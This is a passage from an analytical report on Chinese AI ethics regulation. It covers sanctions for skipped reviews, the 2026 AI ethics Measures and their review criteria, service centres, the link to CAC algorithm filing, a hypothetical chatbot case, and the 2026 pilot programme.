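| Situation | Sanctions under Article 112 |
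|---|---|
| Any violation | An order to correct it |
| The violator received public research funds or made illegal gains | Ending or cancelling the work, recovering the funds and confiscating the gains |
| Serious circumstances | Publicising the violation, other penalties according to law, and a temporary ban from publicly funded research and from applying for permits for the research concerned |

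The people directly responsible can also face penalties. Article 112 authorizes fines for fabricated results and traded papers, but not for ethics violations, which could be fined only under another law or regulation.

It is also unclear whether Article 112 covers a skipped review if the project itself does no harm. Article 113, on breaches of the rules for managing research, may fit such a case better. It allows the authorities to order a correction, issue a warning or public reprimand, and suspend or recover public funds. In serious cases, they can temporarily ban the violator from publicly funded research. Under either article, a company that takes no public money and needs no research permit has less to lose than a university that depends on grants.

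Fraudulent or forged ethics approval can also be punished as research misconduct under *科研失信行为调查处理规则*, rules that MOST and 21 other bodies issued in August 2022. Acts that cause damage or amount to a crime can lead to civil or criminal liability under other laws.

MOST has also updated its procedure for investigating violations in research. *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2026), in force since 20 March 2026, allows investigators to examine documents, inspect laboratories and question witnesses. They normally have six months to finish, can extend this by up to six more, and must hear the accused before deciding. Article 47 allows authorities to follow this procedure for ethics violations under the 2021 law, but the punishment must still come from that law or another one. The long funding bans elsewhere in the 2026 provisions therefore do not automatically apply to a company that skips an ethics review.

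### Published cases

A search found no published cases under the 2023 Measures, though some may exist. It did find misconduct decisions on other grounds. In one, the National Natural Science Foundation of China permanently barred a grant reviewer from reviewing and from applying for its grants, because the reviewer had broken requirements on conduct, conflicts of interest and confidentiality (国家自然科学基金委员会, 2025). The foundation acted under its own rules and the 2022 misconduct rules.

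Violations of the 2023 Measures could easily stay out of public view. An institution can investigate and discipline a researcher without announcing it, and the Measures do not require the authorities to publish their decisions. Under the 2026 provisions, authorities should publish decisions on violations that have a wide impact and attract much public attention, but they can withhold state secrets, commercial secrets and private information.

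## The AI-specific rules of 2025 and 2026 and the link to algorithm filing

On 7 August 2025, MIIT published draft ethics rules specifically for AI and took comments until 22 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence*. The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), listed eleven bodies as its authors, including the CAC, which had not co-issued the 2023 Measures.

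MIIT and nine other departments adopted the final text, the 2026 AI Measures, on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the ministry announced them on 3 April. Under Article 37 of the Chinese text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), the rules took effect on the day of issue, two weeks before the announcement.

### How the AI rules rest on the 2023 Measures

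The 2026 AI Measures adapt the general procedure to AI but keep much of it. MIIT's science and technology department explained in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) that the 2023 Measures supply the common rules for all fields, and the new ones refine the scope, application documents, review criteria and simplified procedure. Under Article 35, the 2023 Measures still govern whatever the AI rules omit. For example, the AI rules set no voting threshold, so a committee's decision still needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present.

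The AI rules set deadlines for appeals, which the 2023 Measures lack. An applicant has three working days to appeal, and if the grounds are sufficient, the committee has seven working days to make a new decision. In an emergency, the first review of a listed project should normally take no more than 36 hours, which leaves time for the expert review within the overall 72-hour limit.

MIIT now has the leading role in AI ethics governance, for which it shares responsibility with other departments, and it interprets the new rules with them. MOST still guides science ethics supervision nationwide and runs the registration platform. Under Article 22, a private AI company applies for expert re-review to the department its province has put in charge of AI ethics. Companies owned by the central government apply to a ministry.

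The rules cover AI research and development that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The draft lists "public order" and never names protecting the Party as an aim, but CSET's introduction to the draft interprets its purpose as keeping AI from endangering lives or undermining "the Communist Party-led social order". This interpretation has some basis, because Article 3 requires compliance with China's constitution, which affirms the Party's leadership, and one entry on the re-review list concerns systems that guide social consciousness. But public order is a broader term, and a committee could also apply it to software that spreads false earthquake warnings.

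The draft cited only the 2021 law on scientific progress as a basis for penalties. The final text adds the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. These laws provide for fines, but only for breaches of their own provisions. A regulator could use them against a company that mishandles personal data when training a model. If a company only skips an ethics review, the regulator would probably have to rely on the 2021 law, which has weaker sanctions.

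### Six review criteria

Article 15 tells committees to concentrate on six subjects:

| Criterion | What the committee checks |
|---|---|
| Human wellbeing | Scientific and social value, and whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Fairness | The selection of training data, the design of the system, and safeguards against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" |
| Control and trustworthiness | Whether the system withstands extreme conditions and interference, whether users can intervene in its basic operation, and plans for monitoring and emergencies |
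| Transparency | Reasonable disclosure of the system's purpose, logic and risks, and technical means of making it easier to explain |
| Traceability | Logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems, and the qualifications of the staff |
| Privacy | Protection of private data during collection, storage, processing and use |

These criteria are more specific than the principles in the 2023 Measures. A committee can ask to see the logs or watch a user stop the system. But the criteria, like the older principles, contain no numerical limits.

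The draft had five headings, with no separate one for privacy, and the fifth covered both social value and staff qualifications. Some of its other requirements were stricter. It required logs that would let a developer find the exact stage where a problem arose and identify the person responsible (quoted in Chinese in 戴益斌, *人工智能时代的科技伦理*, 2025). The final text requires "sufficient" records and traceability but does not mention identifying the person responsible. It also drops respect for intellectual property from the list of principles, which matters to developers who train models on copyrighted books or pictures.

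### Who needs a committee, and what happened to misuse

The Chinese draft required institutions to set up an AI ethics committee if they had "the conditions" to do so. This would have tied the duty to an institution's resources regardless of risk, so a poor company with dangerous projects might not have needed a committee. The final text instead follows Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which bases the duty on whether the research involves an ethically sensitive area.

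Article 9 is more naturally read as keeping the condition about sensitive areas, because it refers to Article 4. Geopolitechs includes that reference in its own translation, but writes that all universities, research institutions and companies engaged in AI development must establish committees. The AI rules do not define a sensitive area either, so the uncertainty for companies remains.

赵精武, a legal scholar at Beihang University, had argued for a limited duty before the draft appeared. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025), 赵 describes existing reviews as formalistic and hollow, and traces the problem to confusion about what they are for. The article recommends requiring review committees only for sensitive research, and having regulators consider review results together with security assessments when they choose how to control a system.

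The final text narrows the risk assessment that a developer must submit. In CSET's translation of the draft, the assessment had to cover risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology. The final version mentions only the expected application, though it adds measures for monitoring risks and giving early warning. For example, the developer of a program that clones voices for film dubbing could write only about dubbing, whereas the draft would have required the developer to also consider criminals using the program to imitate a victim's relatives.

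A committee can still ask about misuse by criminals. The 2022 Opinions include preventing misuse among their principles, and Article 9 of the 2023 Measures requires an account of possible ethical risks without limiting it to intended uses. But the developer no longer has to raise the subject first. This is a significant loss for general-purpose AI, because many of the most serious dangers come from uses the developer did not intend.

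### Service centres

Provincial authorities and ministries may set up service centres that institutions can commission to review AI projects. The centres can also train staff, give advice and carry out expert re-reviews. They must register on the national platform, file annual reports and have full-time staff who can conduct reviews.

The service centres matter most to companies, few of which had an adequate committee in the 2024 survey. Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures directs institutions without a committee, and developers who have no institution, to a service centre instead of another institution's committee. However, the authorities are not obliged to create a centre. Where none exists, a company might be able to commission another institution's committee under the 2023 Measures, but the AI rules do not confirm this.

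The draft would have let authorities entrust a re-review to the same centre that did the first review, so a centre could have checked its own work. The final text bars a centre from doing both reviews for the same project. Two centres could still re-review each other's cases, and the rules do not cover what a centre may charge or how often it may work for the same client. A centre also has more procedural freedom than a committee, because Article 14 lets it treat the rules for committee meetings as a reference.

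### Algorithm filing

Algorithm filing is a separate procedure run by the CAC. A company that offers certain algorithms or AI services to the public gives the regulator information about itself and the system, and for some services it must also carry out a security assessment. A company must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", roughly the ability to affect public debate or move people to act together.

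解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, describe three sets of rules that use this test:

- The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which extend to search results.
- The 2023 rules on deep synthesis, under which companies that supply the technology must also file if they meet the test.
- The 2023 rules on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, which need a security assessment and a filing or registration. These rules exclude research and internal use.

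The test resembles the re-review list's entry on systems with "the capacity to mobilise society through public opinion and to guide social consciousness", but differs in two ways. The filing test has "or" where the Chinese list entry has "and". Filing concerns a service that a company provides, while the list concerns research and development, which starts earlier. A company may therefore have to file a service that was never on the list, or may develop a listed system that it never has to file.

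Geopolitechs says that the system requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, but the 2026 AI Measures contain no such requirement. The CAC's older rule that companies must have an ethics review system better supports the claim. Zhong Lun also reported in 2023 that a working ethics committee had become a vital criterion for AI companies that wanted to register algorithms. This suggests that a company may have to show the CAC that it has a committee, but it does not establish that the company must prove the committee approved the particular algorithm.

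### When filing can replace expert re-review

Both sets of ethics rules allow some listed projects to skip expert re-review. Under Article 34 of MOST's Chinese text of the 2023 Measures, a project may skip it if the state already requires administrative approval or a similar control that covers ethics. Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures applies this exemption to AI and expressly adds registration and filing to the controls that qualify. Its examples are deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. MIIT's department says the purpose is to reduce the compliance burden on companies.

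The exemption depends on whether compliance with science and technology ethics is an "approval condition, oversight content". The Chinese text separates the two phrases with a comma used for lists, and translators disagree on whether it means "and" or "or". CSET uses "and" in its translation of the draft article, which has the same structure, while Geopolitechs uses "or" for the final text. "Or" makes better sense because a filing is not formally an approval and so may have no approval conditions. If both were required, filing could rarely qualify, even though Article 26 names it.

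The exemption removes only the second review. The institution's committee or a service centre must still examine the project, and Article 30 requires the institution to register a listed activity on the national platform. Article 34 also contains a reminder that regulators and institutions must strictly fulfil their ethical oversight duties when they skip re-review. Article 26 does not repeat this reminder, but the reminder should still apply through Article 35.

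### A public chatbot under both procedures

Suppose a private company wants to develop a chatbot that answers the public's questions about news and politics. It would face these steps:

| Stage | Ethics review | CAC procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | The committee or a service centre reviews the plan, and someone must decide whether the project is on the list | None, because the generative AI rules exclude development without a public service |
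| After a first approval | If the project is listed, the province arranges expert re-review, unless Article 26 exempts it | None |
| Launch | The company reports any change in the ethical risks | Security assessment, and filing or registration |
| Operation | Follow-up at least every 12 months, or every six if the project is listed | Labels on generated content and action against illegal content |

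The company cannot be sure that the chatbot is on the list. The chatbot's answers might shape what millions of people think about a political question, which looks like guiding social consciousness. But each user talks to it alone, and it gives them no obvious way to organise. One committee might conclude that it lacks the capacity for mobilisation, and another that influence on that scale is enough. The CAC's test is easier to meet because influence on public opinion can be enough.

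If the chatbot is listed, it is also unclear when the exemption applies. Expert re-review should take place before development, but the company files only when it offers the service. 解 and colleagues read Article 26 as covering activities that have completed a filing that included ethics review. On that reading, a new chatbot could not use the exemption when development starts, and the article would mainly help companies that change a product they have already filed. A looser reading would exempt any project that will later have to be filed. That fits MIIT's aim of reducing companies' burden, but it would let development begin before any outside body had looked at the risks.

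Article 26 also does not state who grants the exemption. It provides only that re-review "may" no longer take place. The company's committee might decide alone, or the province might insist on confirming the exemption. If the committee can decide alone, the best-known chatbots could avoid review by the outside panel, while a listed system that a company uses only internally would still need that review because no filing applies.

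Rules in force since July 2026 require a security assessment before a company launches a service, such as a companion chatbot, that imitates a human personality and offers sustained emotional interaction. Such a chatbot can strongly affect a user's emotions, which is one criterion in the list's entry on human-machine fusion systems, but neither set of ethics rules explains whether a conversation on a phone counts as "fusion".

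### Large models in training

The AI list repeats word for word the last three entries of the 2023 list, on human-machine fusion, influence over the public and highly autonomous decisions. None of the three depends on how much computing power a developer uses or on the model's general capabilities. The list does not cover a model just because it can write computer viruses or help design a pathogen.

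Training a large model may still need an ordinary ethics review. Whether it also needs expert re-review depends largely on the planned use. The application must describe the expected fields of use and user groups, so a committee could treat a model as falling on the re-review list if the developer plans to turn it into a mass-market news assistant. The committee has less reason to do so if the developer describes an identical model as a general research model.

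The entry on autonomous systems might cover more than robots and vehicles. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a committee could apply the entry to an AI agent that defends or attacks computer networks. But an agent that writes ordinary software would probably fall outside the entry, however capable it was.

Developers often discover what a model can do only during or after training. Project leaders must still report changes in capability, and a listed project whose risks change substantially must repeat both reviews. But if a project is not on the list, a sudden gain in capability does not by itself trigger expert re-review. MIIT and MOST can add such models to the list at any time.

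### The 2026 pilot programme

On 9 May 2026, MIIT's general office announced a pilot programme to put the new rules into practice. It would begin in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI innovation and application, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Each province had until 20 May to nominate one or two cities and submit a plan, and the pilots were to run from 1 June to 30 November.

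SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the pilot's main tasks. Cities were to help institutions set up ethics committees, build service centres and review real projects. Provincial authorities had to organise at least three expert re-reviews during the pilot and use the experience to suggest changes to the list. The programme was also to produce more than five standards, a database of ethics cases and technical tools for reviewers.

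The minimum of three re-reviews suggests that the procedure was still uncommon two and a half years after the 2023 Measures took effect. Three cases could reveal practical problems, such as a shortage of experts or missing documents, but not whether panels in different provinces would decide similar projects the same way. A province that chose only straightforward cases would also learn little about the unclear entries on the list.

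On 26 August, MIIT vice-minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that the ministry was organising multiple cities to carry out AI ethics reviews and services. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), which reported the remark, gave no figures for cities, reviews or refusals. At the end of the pilot, each city must send MIIT a summary report, and the regions that perform best are to receive publicity, favourable policies and funding.
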